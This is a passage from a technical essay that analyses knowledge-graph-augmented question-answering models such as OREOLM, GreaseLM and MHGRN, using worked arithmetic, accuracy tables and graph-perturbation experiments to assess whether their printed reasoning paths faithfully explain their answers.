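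The vector also doesn't record the relations or the route. If Rome had also led to the euro, its share would have merged with France's. Later systems avoid this loss by giving the language model its paths as text. For example, *Ontology-Guided Reverse Thinking Makes Large Language Models Stronger* (2025) writes complete reasoning paths into the prompt.

The language model also gets a vector after the first hop, and in this example that vector is 70% France and 30% Rome. If the model's weights already link France with the euro, that vector may be enough to produce the answer, wherever the second hop ends.

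### What the 0.42 measures

Hu and colleagues derive their architecture from a formula that treats the path as a hidden variable:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{\rho} P(\rho \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, \rho)$$

Here $q$ is now the question, $a$ is an answer and $\rho$ is a path, or one path per mention if there are several mentions. To follow this formula literally, we would run the language model once for each of the three paths and average its answer probabilities with weights of 0.42, 0.30 and 0.28. We could then calculate how much each path contributed to the final answer's probability.

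OREOLM instead averages the entity vectors first and runs the language model once on the blend. The answer's probability is far from a linear function of the vector, so the two procedures can give different results. The euro makes up 0.42 of the blend, but we can't read that number as its path's share of the credit for the answer.

Even the 0.42 depends on which version of the walk we run. The equation divides separately for each entity that the walk is leaving. The pseudocode in the same paper multiplies each edge's relation weight by the probability of the entity it leaves, and by one over that entity's number of edges, and then divides by the total over all edges at once. At the first hop of our example the results are identical, because every edge in play leaves Paris. At the second, the pseudocode gives:

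$$\text{euro}: \ 0.70 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.48 = 0.168$$

$$\text{Europe}: \ 0.70 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.32 = 0.112$$

$$\text{Italy}: \ 0.30 \times 1 \times 0.32 = 0.096$$

These add up to 0.376, and dividing by that total gives the euro about 0.45, Europe 0.30 and Italy 0.26.

The gap is small here but can be very large. Suppose the language model gives "currency" a probability of 0.95 as the second relation and "located in" only 0.01. Under the equation, Rome's whole 0.30 still goes to Italy, and the euro gets 0.69. Under the pseudocode, the low probability of "located in" reduces Italy's share to below 0.01, and the euro's rises to 0.98. The pseudocode lets the second hop correct a mistake made at the first, which seems better for answering questions. But the probability of a whole path is then no longer the product of the probabilities printed for its hops.

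### What pre-training rewards

Question-answering data sets cover too few facts to train embeddings for nearly five million entities, so Hu and colleagues pre-train OREOLM on Wikipedia, whose links show which entities a passage mentions. They hide some of the text, mostly entity names, and train the model to restore it. When they hide an entity's name, they hide every mention of that entity in the passage so that the model can't copy the name. They train it to reduce the masked-span loss, which is the sum of its errors on the hidden text.

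This loss could in principle teach the model everything, including how to walk, but the embeddings start out random. The walk therefore returns irrelevant entities, and the language model, as Hu and colleagues put it, "learns to ignore the knowledge". Once it ignores the result marker, training has no useful signal for improving the walk, so they add two more losses.

The entity loss applies to mentions that remain visible. It trains the model to match the vector of the entity marker before a mention to the embedding of the correct entity, and to keep it apart from the embeddings of the other entities in the batch. The embedding of France therefore picks up some information about the contexts in which Wikipedia mentions France. This helps the language model, but it makes information from the graph harder to distinguish from information from text. If those contexts often include the euro,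 the vector for France could carry information about the euro into the language model without any currency edge.

The path loss trains the relation predictions. For each visible entity, Hu and colleagues find every path of up to two hops that leads to a hidden entity. They collect all the relations that occur at a given hop on any of these paths, and give each the same share of the label. If $y_{i,r}^{(t)}$ is the share for relation $r$ at hop $t$ from mention $i$, the loss is

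$$L_{\text{path}} = -\sum_i \sum_t \sum_r y_{i,r}^{(t)} \log \gamma_{i,r}^{(t)}.$$

Suppose a passage contains the sentence "Ann was born in Lyon" with "Lyon" hidden. In the graph, Ann was born in Lyon and lives there, her employer has its headquarters there, and her spouse was born there. The label for the first hop is then one quarter each for "born in", "lives in", "employer" and "spouse", although the sentence is about Ann's birth. The first-hop loss is lowest, at 1.39, when the model spreads its probability evenly over the four relations. If it instead puts 0.97 on "born in" and 0.01 on each of the others, the loss rises to 3.46.

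Hu and colleagues call this supervision weak for related reasons: the right relation depends on the context, and some of the paths lead to other entities as well as the hidden one. They rely on the masked-span loss to separate good paths from bad, which works only when the paths send different embeddings to the language model. "Born in" and "lives in" both send the embedding of Lyon, so the loss on Ann's sentence doesn't distinguish between them. Learning which to follow requires other passages, about people who moved away from their birthplace.

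With enough such passages, the model probably does learn to prefer "born in" for sentences about births. But it is learning which relations tend to lead to the missing entity in texts of a certain kind. If a path reaches the right entity for a poor reason, training discourages it only in passages where it leads to the wrong one, as with training on answers alone.

### Accuracy with and without the graph

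Hu and colleagues mainly tested OREOLM closed-book, with no text passages for the model to consult. The scores below, for T5-large, are percentages of answers that exactly matched a reference answer. The last two data sets consist of multi-hop questions.

| Data set | T5-large alone | OREOLM, one hop | OREOLM, two hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 28.5 | 30.6 | 31.0 |
| WebQuestions | 30.6 | 32.8 | 34.3 |
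| TriviaQA | 35.9 | 39.1 | 40.0 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 16.7 | 24.5 | 27.1 |
| HotpotQA | 25.3 | 28.2 | 31.4 |

The largest gain is 10.4 points, on ComplexWebQuestions, but the version limited to one hop already achieves 7.8 of those points. Either many of the questions need only one fact that T5 lacks, or the first retrieved entity is enough of a hint for the language model to answer the question. The second hop contributes a larger share of the gain on HotpotQA, at 3.2 of 6.1 points.

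These 2022 results come from a language model with 0.74 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Even then, a larger model could make up for not having a graph. T5, with 11 billion parameters and no graph, scored higher than the two-hop OREOLM on Natural Questions (32.6) and much higher on TriviaQA (50.1), but slightly lower on HotpotQA (30.2). The graph also helped less when the model had access to text. When Hu and colleagues added OREOLM to a large system that retrieves and reads Wikipedia passages, its Natural Questions score rose from 51.4 to 53.2.

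The most dramatic improvement came from RoBERTa on WebQuestionsSP, in a version of the task where every answer is an entity in Wikidata and the model has only to pick it out. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 80.9%. Hu and colleagues also trained reduced versions of the system, which help to show where the rise came from:

| System | WebQuestionsSP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 43.5 |
| RoBERTa with triples added as text, masked-span loss | 47.1 |
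| Two-hop OREOLM, no pre-training | 46.9 |
| Two-hop OREOLM, masked-span loss only | 51.9 |
| Two-hop OREOLM, masked-span and entity losses | 68.4 |
| Two-hop OREOLM, all three losses | 80.9 |

The architecture helps little until the model has learned to use it. Giving RoBERTa the triples as text, with the same masked-span training, doesn't help much either. The entity loss then adds 16.5 points, and the path loss adds another 12.5. The gain from the path loss is the best sign in these results that steering the walk matters, since that loss acts directly on the choice of relations. Hu and colleagues did not report a version with the path loss but without the entity loss, so we can't tell how much the walk could help without well-trained entity embeddings.

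None of these versions keeps the entity embeddings but removes the walk. An earlier system, Entities as Experts, whose memory consists of entity embeddings, scored 62.4% on the same task. The comparison is rough because the system differs from OREOLM in other ways, but it suggests that a good part of the improvement over RoBERTa could come from a large store of learned entity embeddings. OREOLM's store adds about 0.68 billion parameters to a model that has 0.12 billion. A second hop makes little difference here, since the one-hop version scored 80.1%, a difference of about seven of the 841 test questions.

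The results therefore show that OREOLM as a whole improves accuracy, probably in part because it is trained to choose relations. Testing whether a particular answer depended on its printed path requires an intervention, and Hu and colleagues ran one by removing edges.

### The limits that its authors give

OREOLM stops at two hops. Hu and colleagues briefly tried three and got no improvement. They suspect the path loss is partly responsible, because the number of irrelevant paths to a hidden entity grows exponentially with the number of hops, so the labels include many relations unrelated to the text. They also suggest that a simple network may translate the graph's results badly for some transformer layers, because lower and upper layers represent text very differently.

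OREOLM relies on an outside model for entity linking. If that model links "Paris" to the wrong entity, every path from that entity starts in the wrong place, even though each step may still be a true fact. OREOLM also needs pre-training, because its entity table is too large to learn from question-answering data alone. For T5-large, this takes about a week on eight GPUs.

Hu and colleagues assume that the paths from different mentions are independent, an assumption they themselves call unreasonable. Suppose a question asks for a film with a certain director and a certain actor. One walk spreads over the director's films and the other over the actor's. If the director made ten films and the actor appeared in twenty, the one film they share might get a tenth of the first distribution and a twentieth of the second. The walk doesn't multiply the two distributions to find that film, so the language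 model has to work out the overlap from two averages. The most probable path from each mention may also end at the wrong film.

### GreaseLM's single interaction node

GreaseLM, which appeared earlier the same year, also exchanges information between a language model and a graph at several layers, but it doesn't walk. Zhang, Bosselut and colleagues (2022), in *GreaseLM*, start by cutting out a piece of the graph with at most 200 entities related to the question and a candidate answer. They add one interaction token to the text and one interaction node to the graph, and connect that node to the entities that the text mentions. At each shared layer, the language model updates the text while a graph neural network with attention updates the entities. A small network then mixes the token's vector with the node's:

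$$[h_{\text{int}}\,;\, e_{\text{int}}] = \mathrm{MInt}\left([\tilde{h}_{\text{int}}\,;\, \tilde{e}_{\text{int}}]\right)$$

Here $\tilde{h}_{\text{int}}$ and $\tilde{e}_{\text{int}}$ are the vectors of the interaction token and the interaction node before mixing, and the same letters without the tilde are the vectors afterwards. The semicolon joins the two vectors end to end, and MInt is the mixing network. Within these layers, text and graph exchange information only through this one pair of vectors, whereas OREOLM gives each mention its own channel. On the multiple-choice data set CommonsenseQA, removing the mixing step reduced accuracy from 78.5% to 76.5%, still above the 73.1% of RoBERTa alone.

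Hu and colleagues say they chose a walk over a graph neural network because a walk follows relations in the order a person would. In a graph neural network, each entity receives information from its neighbours. If the answer is two hops from the starting entity, the first layer has to pass information about it across the last relation in the path, before the network has worked out the first relation. This objection applies less to GreaseLM, because in a multiple-choice test the piece of graph it processes already contains the candidate answer.

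The choice also affects how a path can be read from each system. OREOLM computes a probability for every relation and entity at every hop, so a path can be read from the probabilities that the walk uses. GreaseLM has no such hop-by-hop sequence. To illustrate its reasoning, Zhang and colleagues search outward from the interaction node along edges with high attention weights. In their example, attention to "bug" rises and then falls, which they find fitting for a question that contains the word "unlikely". This evidence comes from a single question and is of the kind at issue in the dispute over attention weights.

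## What OREOLM's published paths do and do not explain

Hu and colleagues write in their abstract that OREOLM "provides reasoning paths as rationales to interpret the model's decision". They support this with an experiment that deletes edges from the graph, and with twenty example questions printed beside their paths. The experiment is good evidence that the walk can affect answers. The printed paths are much less convincing, because most of them could not justify the answer next to them, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether the answers depended on the paths.

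### Deleting a relation from the graph

The experiment uses EntityQuestions, a data set in which each question comes from a single Wikidata triple. For example, one edge in the graph directly answers "What is the capital of France?" Hu and colleagues tested the RoBERTa version of OREOLM, already trained on Natural Questions, on these questions without further training. They then removed every edge of one relation and tested it again, repeating this for each relation separately.

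The one-hop version became much less accurate without the direct edges, while the two-hop version still did well. To see how the two-hop version replaced the missing relations, Hu and colleagues averaged its relation probabilities over the questions about each one and took the top relation at each hop. For "capital", they report two substitute rules, one finding where the president lives and the other finding where the central bank is.

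Deleting the direct edges is an intervention on the graph, and the one-hop version serves as a control. Both versions use the same language model, RoBERTa, and had the same kind of pre-training. If RoBERTa could name the capitals from its weights, the one-hop version should also have held up after the deletion. Its drop shows that it relied on the direct edges. The second hop is the most likely reason the other version held up.

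The walk's arithmetic helps explain this. Suppose the model puts 0.80 on "capital", 0.12 on "head of state" and 0.08 on "central bank", and France has one edge of each kind. If we delete the capital edge, the division step rescales the other two, so the president gets 0.60 and the bank 0.40. A one-hop walk ends at the president and the bank, but a second hop along "residence" and "located in" can lead from both to Paris. The language model doesn't have to detect the deletion for this to happen, because it computes the first hop's relation probabilities from the text alone, before it receives anything from the graph.

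Hu and colleagues also attribute OREOLM's higher accuracy mainly to its ability to infer missing facts. The experiment shows that the two-hop version can do this, but not how often questions require it. With T5-large, the one-hop version achieved most of the improvement on four of the five question-answering data sets, which suggests that much of the improvement came from direct facts.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the path printed for a particular question explains its answer, because Hu and colleagues deleted the direct edge but not the edges on the substitute path. To test the president rule, they would have had to remove the president's residence as well and see whether the answer changed.

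Averaging also brings the earlier walkers' mixing problem into the explanation, because the top relations at each hop may not belong to the same path. Suppose 40% of the questions about capitals go through the president and then "residence", 30% through the central bank and then "located in", and 30% through the parliament and then "located in". The top relation is "president" at the first hop and "located in" at the second, so the resulting rule is "president, then located in", a route that none of the questions took.

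The two rules for capitals are "very reasonable guesses", as Hu and colleagues say, but they can give a wrong answer. Germany's capital is Berlin, for example, but its central bank is in Frankfurt. If OREOLM answered "Frankfurt" and printed the central-bank rule, a reader could see the cause of the mistake, provided that the model had really used the rule.

### Twenty questions and their paths

The example paths come from a different model, T5-large with OREOLM, answering Natural Questions. Hu and colleagues print 24 paths for twenty questions, since four questions have two starting entities. Each path shows its starting entity and relations, but has a question mark in place of every later entity. For the question about the villain of *The Lord of the Rings*, the path starts at the film series, follows "theme" to a question mark, then follows "characters" to another.

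OREOLM's published paths show relations but not the entities along them, so a reader can't check in Wikidata that the paths are traceable. Hu and colleagues could have printed the most likely entities, since OREOLM calculates each entity's probability.

It is also unclear what OREOLM answered. The captions call the rows examples of predictions, but the answer column looks like the data set's reference answers, because four questions have three or four answers each, while T5 writes out only one. Hu and colleagues may have chosen only questions that OREOLM got right, but they don't say so.

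The OREOLM paper doesn't grade the paths, so the verdicts in the table below are based on an interpretation of the relation names, some of which are terse enough to be interpreted differently. "Reversed" marks a relation followed backwards, so "league (reversed)" leads from a league to its members.

| Answer sought | Printed path | Where it leads | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest point in the oceans | ocean: in, lowest point | Lowest point of whatever the ocean is in | Could single it out |
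| Villain of *The Lord of the Rings* | film series: theme, characters | Characters tied to an unnamed theme | Could single it out |
| Actress in the Swedish *Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* | Sweden: speaking, mother tongue (reversed) | All native speakers of Swedish | Many candidates |
| Team that Seattle beat in the Super Bowl | Super Bowl: organizer, league (reversed) | All teams in the league | Many candidates |
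| Girl Romeo loved before Juliet | Romeo: in work, in work (reversed) | All characters in the play | Many candidates |
| Kaurava who survived the Kurukshetra War | Kaurava: in work, in work (reversed); the war: location, live in (reversed) | All characters in the epic; all residents of the place | Many candidates |
| Actress who plays Caroline in a soap opera | the show: in work (reversed), actor | The whole cast | Many candidates |
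| Voice of Mrs. Potato Head | *Toy Story*: series, voice actor | The whole voice cast | Many candidates |
| Where the Bible lists the fruits of the Spirit | Bible: parts, parts | All its books | Many candidates |
| Where the French anthem came from | national anthem: is a (reversed), released in | Origins of all anthems | Many candidates |
| Writer of "The Beat Goes On" | song: album type (reversed), author | All songwriters | Many candidates |
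| Singer of "Where Have All the Flowers Gone" | song: album type (reversed), actor | All performers of songs | Many candidates |
| Label known for southern soul | soul music: genre (reversed), label; independent record label: belong, is a (reversed) | All labels with soul music; a broad class of companies | Many candidates |
| Wave that needs a medium | wave: belong (reversed), belong (reversed) | All subtypes of wave | Many candidates |
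| Sum of kinetic and potential energies | each energy: belong, belong (reversed) | All kinds of energy | Many candidates |
| Where the *Mona Lisa* was during the war | *Mona Lisa*: creator, tomb; World War 2: take place, located (reversed) | Leonardo's grave; everything in the war zones | Wrong reason |
| Country with the most World Cup wins | World Cup: parts, land | Host countries | Wrong reason |
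| Discoverer of islands in the Bahamas | the Bahamas: entry, entry (reversed) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gas released by burning biomass | gas: belong (reversed), as (reversed) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Clubs relegated from the Premier League | Premier League: league (reversed), POB | Birthplaces, if that is what POB means | Unclear |

The path for the deepest point in the oceans comes closest to supporting its answer. If the question mark stands for Earth, the path is a query for Earth's lowest point, and the Mariana Trench is a sensible answer. The path for *The Lord of the Rings* depends more on what the question mark stands for. A theme such as evil might lead to Sauron in particular, but friendship would lead to the wrong characters.

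Thirteen of the twenty questions have paths that reach many candidate answers. The path for the actress in *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* leads from Sweden to its language and then to all the native speakers in the graph. It does not involve the film, so it supports any other Swede equally well. The paths for both song questions start from the word "song" and do not use the titles. The path for the Romeo question reaches Romeo himself and every other character in the play.

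The example that Hu and colleagues use to introduce their approach has this weakness. They ask which cheese goes into cannoli and suppose that the graph lacks the direct fact. They suggest that a path could still lead to ricotta because ricotta and cannoli are both Italian specialities, but mozzarella and Parmesan are Italian specialities too.

The path might only narrow the possible answers, leaving the language model to use the question to choose among them. In the Super Bowl example, the walk would cut about 4.9 million entities down to the league's 32 teams. But choosing Denver from those teams requires the fact that Seattle beat Denver, which is what the question asks for. A model that has learned that fact doesn't need the list. The walk could still help a model that has only partly learned it, by making team names more likely than other words. In that case, the printed path would show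 what made team names more likely, but it wouldn't explain why the model chose Denver.

The *Mona Lisa* path is worse because it reaches an accepted answer through irrelevant facts. Leonardo was buried in a chapel in the grounds of the Château d'Amboise, and remains thought to be his now lie in another chapel there. The château is also one of the four places that the data set accepts for the painting's wartime storage. Every step from the painting to its creator to his tomb is true, but Leonardo's burial place has no bearing on where curators hid the painting during the Second World War. From March 1943 it was kept at the Château de Montal, which no path through Leonardo's tomb could reach.

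The World Cup path has the same fault if "land" means the host country. The World Cup's parts are presumably the individual tournaments, and Brazil hosted those of 1950 and 2014. The path would then reach Brazil as a host rather than as a winner.

These faults don't prove that the paths are unfaithful. OREOLM may really have moved towards Amboise because Leonardo's grave is there, in which case the path would be faithful. To find out, we need to know how much the answer depends on the path.

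### From the printed path to the answer

Each example path shows one relation per hop, presumably the most probable one, since Hu and colleagues chose the relations for their substitute rules that way. But the current entity may have no edge for the language model's most probable relation. Suppose that, starting from Paris, the model gives "currency" a probability of 0.60, "capital of" 0.30 and "twinned with" 0.10. Paris has no currency edge in our small graph, so the division step sends 0.75 of the probability to France and 0.25 to Rome. A printout of the top relation would show "currency", even though it carried none of the probability. With question marks in place of the entities, a reader could not spot the error.

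Even an accurate printout leaves out the other routes that went into the average. And because the language model receives an average after each hop, any useful information may come from partway along the path. The Premier League question is about which clubs will be relegated. The first hop leads from the league to its members, which should include the clubs, and the second seems to lead to birthplaces. If the walk helped with this question, the first hop probably contributed the most.

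The language model can also answer without the walk. The averages go only into the result markers, and the question's words keep their own vectors. In T5, the extra layers are in the encoder, which processes the question. The decoder, which generates the answer, has its own weights and can use the vectors for all the question's words as well as the result markers. It can therefore generate a name that the walk never reached.

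Hu and colleagues deliberately did not restrict OREOLM's answers to nodes or edges in the graph. They criticise earlier systems for usually doing so, which makes those systems useless when the graph lacks the answer. Neural LP has this restriction, which also makes its answers depend on its walk. OREOLM can answer more questions without the restriction, but we have to measure how much each answer depends on the walk.

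### How many answers needed the graph

The accuracy figures give a rough lower limit. Let $b$ be the percentage of questions that a language model answers correctly alone, and $a$ the percentage that it answers correctly with OREOLM. Adding OREOLM may turn some wrong answers into right ones, a share $n$ of all questions, and some right answers into wrong ones, a share $l$. Then

$$a = b + n - l, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge a - b.$$

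Dividing by $a$ gives the minimum share of OREOLM's correct answers that the model alone got wrong. On Natural Questions, T5-large scored 28.5 alone and 31.0 with two hops, so this share is at least 2.5/31.0, or 8%. On WebQuestionsSP, RoBERTa scored 43.5 alone and 80.9 with two hops, so the share is at least 46%.

The true shares could be higher, because the total scores don't show how many questions OREOLM missed that RoBERTa answered correctly by itself. On WebQuestionsSP, the totals also set an upper limit. The two models' scores add up to 124.4%, so their correct answers must overlap on at least 24.4% of the questions. That overlap is 30% of OREOLM's correct answers, so RoBERTa by itself got at most 70% of them wrong.

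Even the lower limits overstate the graph's contribution, because OREOLM also has many more parameters and extra training on Wikipedia with names hidden. That training helps even without a graph. *On the Influence of Masking Policies in Intermediate Pre-training* (2021) reports that hiding names and dates in this way improved the largest T5 model by more than 9% on TriviaQA. Hu and colleagues take their closed-book set-up from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which tested how well T5 answers questions from its weights.

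Hugging Face's model page for *google/t5-small-ssm-nq* provides a direct comparison for T5-large. It lists a score of 30.4 on Natural Questions for a T5-large that had this extra training but no graph. patrickvonplaten edited the page to label the test as the open version of the data set, which Hu and colleagues also use. On that test, OREOLM leads by only 0.6 points, or about 22 of the 3,610 questions. Differences in training could account for a gap that small.

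The table repeats the calculation with each of these comparisons, and with two others from the OREOLM paper:

| Data set | Comparison without OREOLM's walk | Its score | OREOLM | Least share of OREOLM's correct answers that the comparison got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | T5-large | 28.5 | 31.0 | 8% |
| Natural Questions | T5-large with extra Wikipedia training | 30.4 | 31.0 | 2% |
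| WebQuestionsSP | RoBERTa | 43.5 | 80.9 | 46% |
| WebQuestionsSP | RoBERTa with triples as text and extra training | 47.1 | 80.9 | 42% |
| WebQuestionsSP | Entities as Experts | 62.4 | 80.9 | 23% |

The Entities as Experts row is the most relevant to whether walking the graph matters, since that system stores entity embeddings but doesn't walk the graph. Some of the 23% may still come from other differences between the systems.

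So OREOLM clearly offers a benefit on WebQuestionsSP that a plain language model does not. The evidence for a benefit on Natural Questions, the source of all twenty example paths, is very thin. Neither result shows which questions the graph helped with. For a randomly chosen Natural Questions item that OREOLM answered correctly, the figures are compatible with a 98% chance that a graph-free T5-large with similar training would also have answered correctly.

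### The best case for the paths

Hu and colleagues' strongest reply is that the walk takes place before the answer and feeds into it. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a second component explains predictions after they are made, so replacing it would leave the predictions unchanged. Changing OREOLM's relation probabilities, by contrast, usually leads the walk to different entities and gives the language model a different vector. The printed relations come from these same probabilities. The edge-removal experiment confirms that changing the graph can change the answers, and training the model to choose relations made it more accurate.

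This puts OREOLM ahead of a system that generates its reasons after answering. But a component can feed into an answer without having much effect on it. For example, without pre-training, the two-hop version of OREOLM still calculates relation probabilities for every question, so we could print a path for each one, yet it was barely more accurate than RoBERTa alone. Those paths would look as if they came from the same computation as the fully trained version's, but they would have very little influence on the answers.

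Pre-training makes the walk useful on average, but that doesn't show how much the walk matters for a given question. Hu and colleagues do not report testing whether individual answers depend on their printed paths or whether the paths help readers.

To test whether OREOLM's answers depend on its paths, we could start with the *Mona Lisa* question. We could edit the graph to place Leonardo's tomb in a château where the painting never stayed, then ask the question again. If the answer changed from "Château d'Amboise" to the new château, the tomb path would be faithful, even though it is a bad reason for the answer. As a control, we could change Leonardo's birthplace instead, which should not affect the answer. A second test would keep the original graph but replace the vectors that the walk returns with those from an unrelated question. If the answer stayed the same, the model did not need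 the walk's result to produce it. Neither test requires retraining the model, so researchers could run both on thousands of questions and report how often the answer depends on the path.

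## Commonsense question answering with altered graphs and simple counters

Two years before OREOLM appeared, researchers had already tested an older family of systems in both ways, by editing the graph and by replacing the vector it returns. These systems answer multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and several print a path through a graph as the reason for their choice. On one of the two standard data sets, deleting nearly the whole graph left accuracy about the same. A later module that does little more than count edges did at least as well as the elaborate networks on both data sets.

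The data sets are CommonsenseQA, which has 12,102 questions with five choices each, and OpenBookQA, which has 5,957 elementary science questions with four choices each. The graph is ConceptNet, which has about 800,000 entities and 2.5 million edges. Its entities are everyday concepts such as "desk", and its relations include "at location", "used for" and the very loose "related to".

### From two vectors to a score

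For each choice, the system joins the question and the choice into one text, and a language model (BERT or RoBERTa) turns that text into a vector $s$. The system also cuts out the piece of ConceptNet around the concepts named in the text, and a graph module turns this piece into a second vector $g$. A small network $f$ computes a score for question $q$ and choice $a$ from the two vectors together:

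$$\rho(q,a) = f([s\,;\,g])$$

The system picks the choice with the highest score. Because $f$ receives $s$ directly, the system can answer from the text alone, as OREOLM can.

The systems differ mainly in the graph module. A relation network computes a vector for each path from a question concept to a choice concept, then averages these vectors using attention weights. The path with the largest weight serves as the explanation. *SalKG* (Chan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a network doesn't use the middle concept in two-hop paths.

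Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, introduced MHGRN, which handles many more paths at a manageable cost. Each choice concept receives messages along every path up to a set number of hops. The weight of a path from concept $j$ to concept $i$ is

$$\alpha(j, r_1, \dots, r_k, i) = p\big(\phi(j), r_1, \dots, r_k, \phi(i) \mid s\big)$$

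where $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the relations and $\phi$ gives a concept's type: named in the question, named in the choice, or neither. To print an explanation, Feng and colleagues take the choice concept and the path length with the highest attention, and then the path to that concept with the highest $\alpha$. They illustrate such evidence with a path that goes from "child" to "classroom" by "at location", and on to "schoolroom" by "synonym".

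The formula for $\alpha$ uses relations and concept types but not concept names. "Child" and "desk" are both question concepts, so paths from them to "schoolroom" get the same weight if their relations are the same. The message along the path carries the starting concept's embedding but nothing from the middle concept, "classroom", which a reader may well find the most convincing part of the explanation. We could replace "classroom" with any concept that has the same two edges, and the message would be identical.

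*QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) connects the text and the graph more closely. It adds a node that represents the whole question and answer choice, and links it to every concept named in them. A language model rates how relevant each concept is to the question, and only the top 200 concepts are kept. Text and graph then exchange information through five layers of a graph neural network, and the final score depends on the text vector, the added node and an average over the graph. To explain an answer, Yasunaga and colleagues start at the added node and trace the edges with high attention weights. In one example, the trace goes from "elevator" and "basement" to "building" and then to the answer, "office building". The dispute over attention weights applies to all three explanations, since each one uses the weights to pick out a path or a subgraph without changing anything to test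 whether the answer changes.

### Altering every edge in ConceptNet

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained a relation network and MHGRN, both with BERT, on the original ConceptNet. They then froze the weights, altered every edge in the graph and tested the models again.

They altered the graph in five ways. One edge, for example, links "child" to "classroom" by the relation "at location". Relation swapping exchanges this relation with that of another random edge. Relation replacement substitutes the relation that a separate scoring model scores as least plausible for the two concepts. Edge rewiring keeps the relation but links "child" to a concept that is not its neighbour, instead of to "classroom". Edge deletion removes this edge and all but ten of the others in the graph. The fifth method also replaces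 relations, but uses reinforcement learning to choose the replacements.

Raman and colleagues also ran controls that bypass the graph by replacing the vector $g$ with zeros or random numbers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA, relation network | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, relation network | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph module (BERT alone) | 53.41 | 53.41 | 62.00 | 62.00 |
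| Intact | 56.87 | 57.21 | 66.80 | 68.00 |
| Relations swapped | 53.42 | 53.42 | 67.00 | 67.30 |
| Relations replaced | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Edges rewired | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.60 | 67.00 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 52.21 | 51.00 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Relations replaced by the learner | 55.21 | 55.52 | 67.30 | 67.70 |
| Graph vector set to zero | 53.10 | 53.99 | 64.80 | 66.40 |
| Graph vector random | 52.60 | 52.48 | 64.75 | 65.90 |

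On OpenBookQA, the relation network scores 66.80 both with the intact graph and with only ten edges left. Ten edges can affect only a handful of questions, so for nearly all questions the network has no path to reason with or display. It still keeps its full 4.8-point lead over BERT alone.

That lead must come from somewhere other than the edges. In the zero-vector control, which removes all information from the graph, the relation network still keeps 2.8 of its 4.8 points and MHGRN keeps 4.4 of its 6.0. The "no graph" model is a separate network, trained separately. Training BERT together with the graph module may have made BERT better at these questions, or one training run may simply have gone better than another. Either way, comparing a system that has a graph with one that never had one is a poor way to measure what the graph contributes to answers. The comparison between OREOLM and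 plain T5 has the same problem.

CommonsenseQA gives nearly the opposite result. The intact graph improves the relation network by 3.5 points and MHGRN by 3.8, and all four simple alterations eliminate these gains. Swapping is the most informative alteration because it preserves every connection between concepts and only shuffles the labels, so the gains depend on which relation joins which concepts. The gains also shrink gradually, and with relation replacement MHGRN falls to the level of BERT alone once about 60% of the edges have changed. The claim in Raman and colleagues' introduction that extensive alteration has "little to no effect on performance" is right for OpenBookQA, but for CommonsenseQA it is only partly true, and only of the learned alteration.

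The difference likely comes from the source of the questions. CommonsenseQA's questions and answers were built from concepts and relations in ConceptNet, so an intact edge will often link a question to the right choice. OpenBookQA's questions were not built from the graph, so it may contain little that helps answer them.

For OpenBookQA, the experiment is strong evidence that the printed paths do not explain the models' accuracy. For CommonsenseQA, it shows that the graph as a whole matters, which is necessary but not sufficient for the paths to explain anything. Raman and colleagues altered all the edges at once, so we can't tell whether an answer depended on the path with the most attention or on the many other edges around it. They also compared accuracies rather than individual answers, and two models that both score 66.80 could disagree on many questions.

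### What the learned alteration can show

At each step, the reinforcement learner draws a concept at random, picks one of that concept's edges and chooses a new relation for it from a shortlist of highly implausible ones. Its reward is higher when the frozen model's predictions stay close to the correct answers. These changes lower ConceptNet's average edge plausibility from 0.94 to about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA is still 55.21% for the relation network and 55.52% for MHGRN, so the models keep a little over half of the accuracy gain they got from the intact graph.

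An obvious objection is that the reward favours alterations that keep the model accurate, so stable accuracy is unsurprising. The learner searches an enormous number of possible nonsensical graphs for one that happens to work. The simple replacement method makes the graph about equally implausible without such a search, and it lowers the models' accuracy to that of BERT alone.

The objection is right that a model can still depend on an altered graph. Suppose training has led MHGRN to treat "antonym" and "not desires" similarly. The learner can then replace one with the other, and the edge will help the model as much as it did before. Such a model still relies on the altered edge, and deleting that edge could change its answer.

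But the result still counts against treating the paths as reasons for the answers. Raman and colleagues give an example question about someone who decides not to print his cards because he wants them to be more personal. With the original graph, the top path says that "print" is an antonym of "handwritten". With the altered graph, it says that "print" does not desire "handwritten". The model answered correctly in both cases. If it does equally well with either edge, the first edge's meaning to an English speaker can't be why it worked. Such a path might be faithful, in that the answer depends on it, while the support a reader finds in it is a coincidence.

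Raman and colleagues suggest that altered graphs may also sometimes work well because ConceptNet contains bad relation labels, which a replacement can accidentally correct. This might explain why an altered graph occasionally does slightly better than the original, but it can't explain much about a graph whose average plausibility has fallen by two-thirds.

### How people rated the paths

In a second experiment, Raman and colleagues asked whether people find the paths sensible. They sampled 30 questions that MHGRN had answered correctly in the CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA test sets, and took the path with the highest attention for each answer choice. Three people rated every path from 0 to 1 for readability (whether it makes sense) and usability (whether it is relevant to the question and that choice). A majority vote settled each rating.

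| Graph | CommonsenseQA, readability | CommonsenseQA, usability | OpenBookQA, readability | OpenBookQA, usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.360 | 0.081 | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| Altered by the learner | 0.353 | 0.115 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

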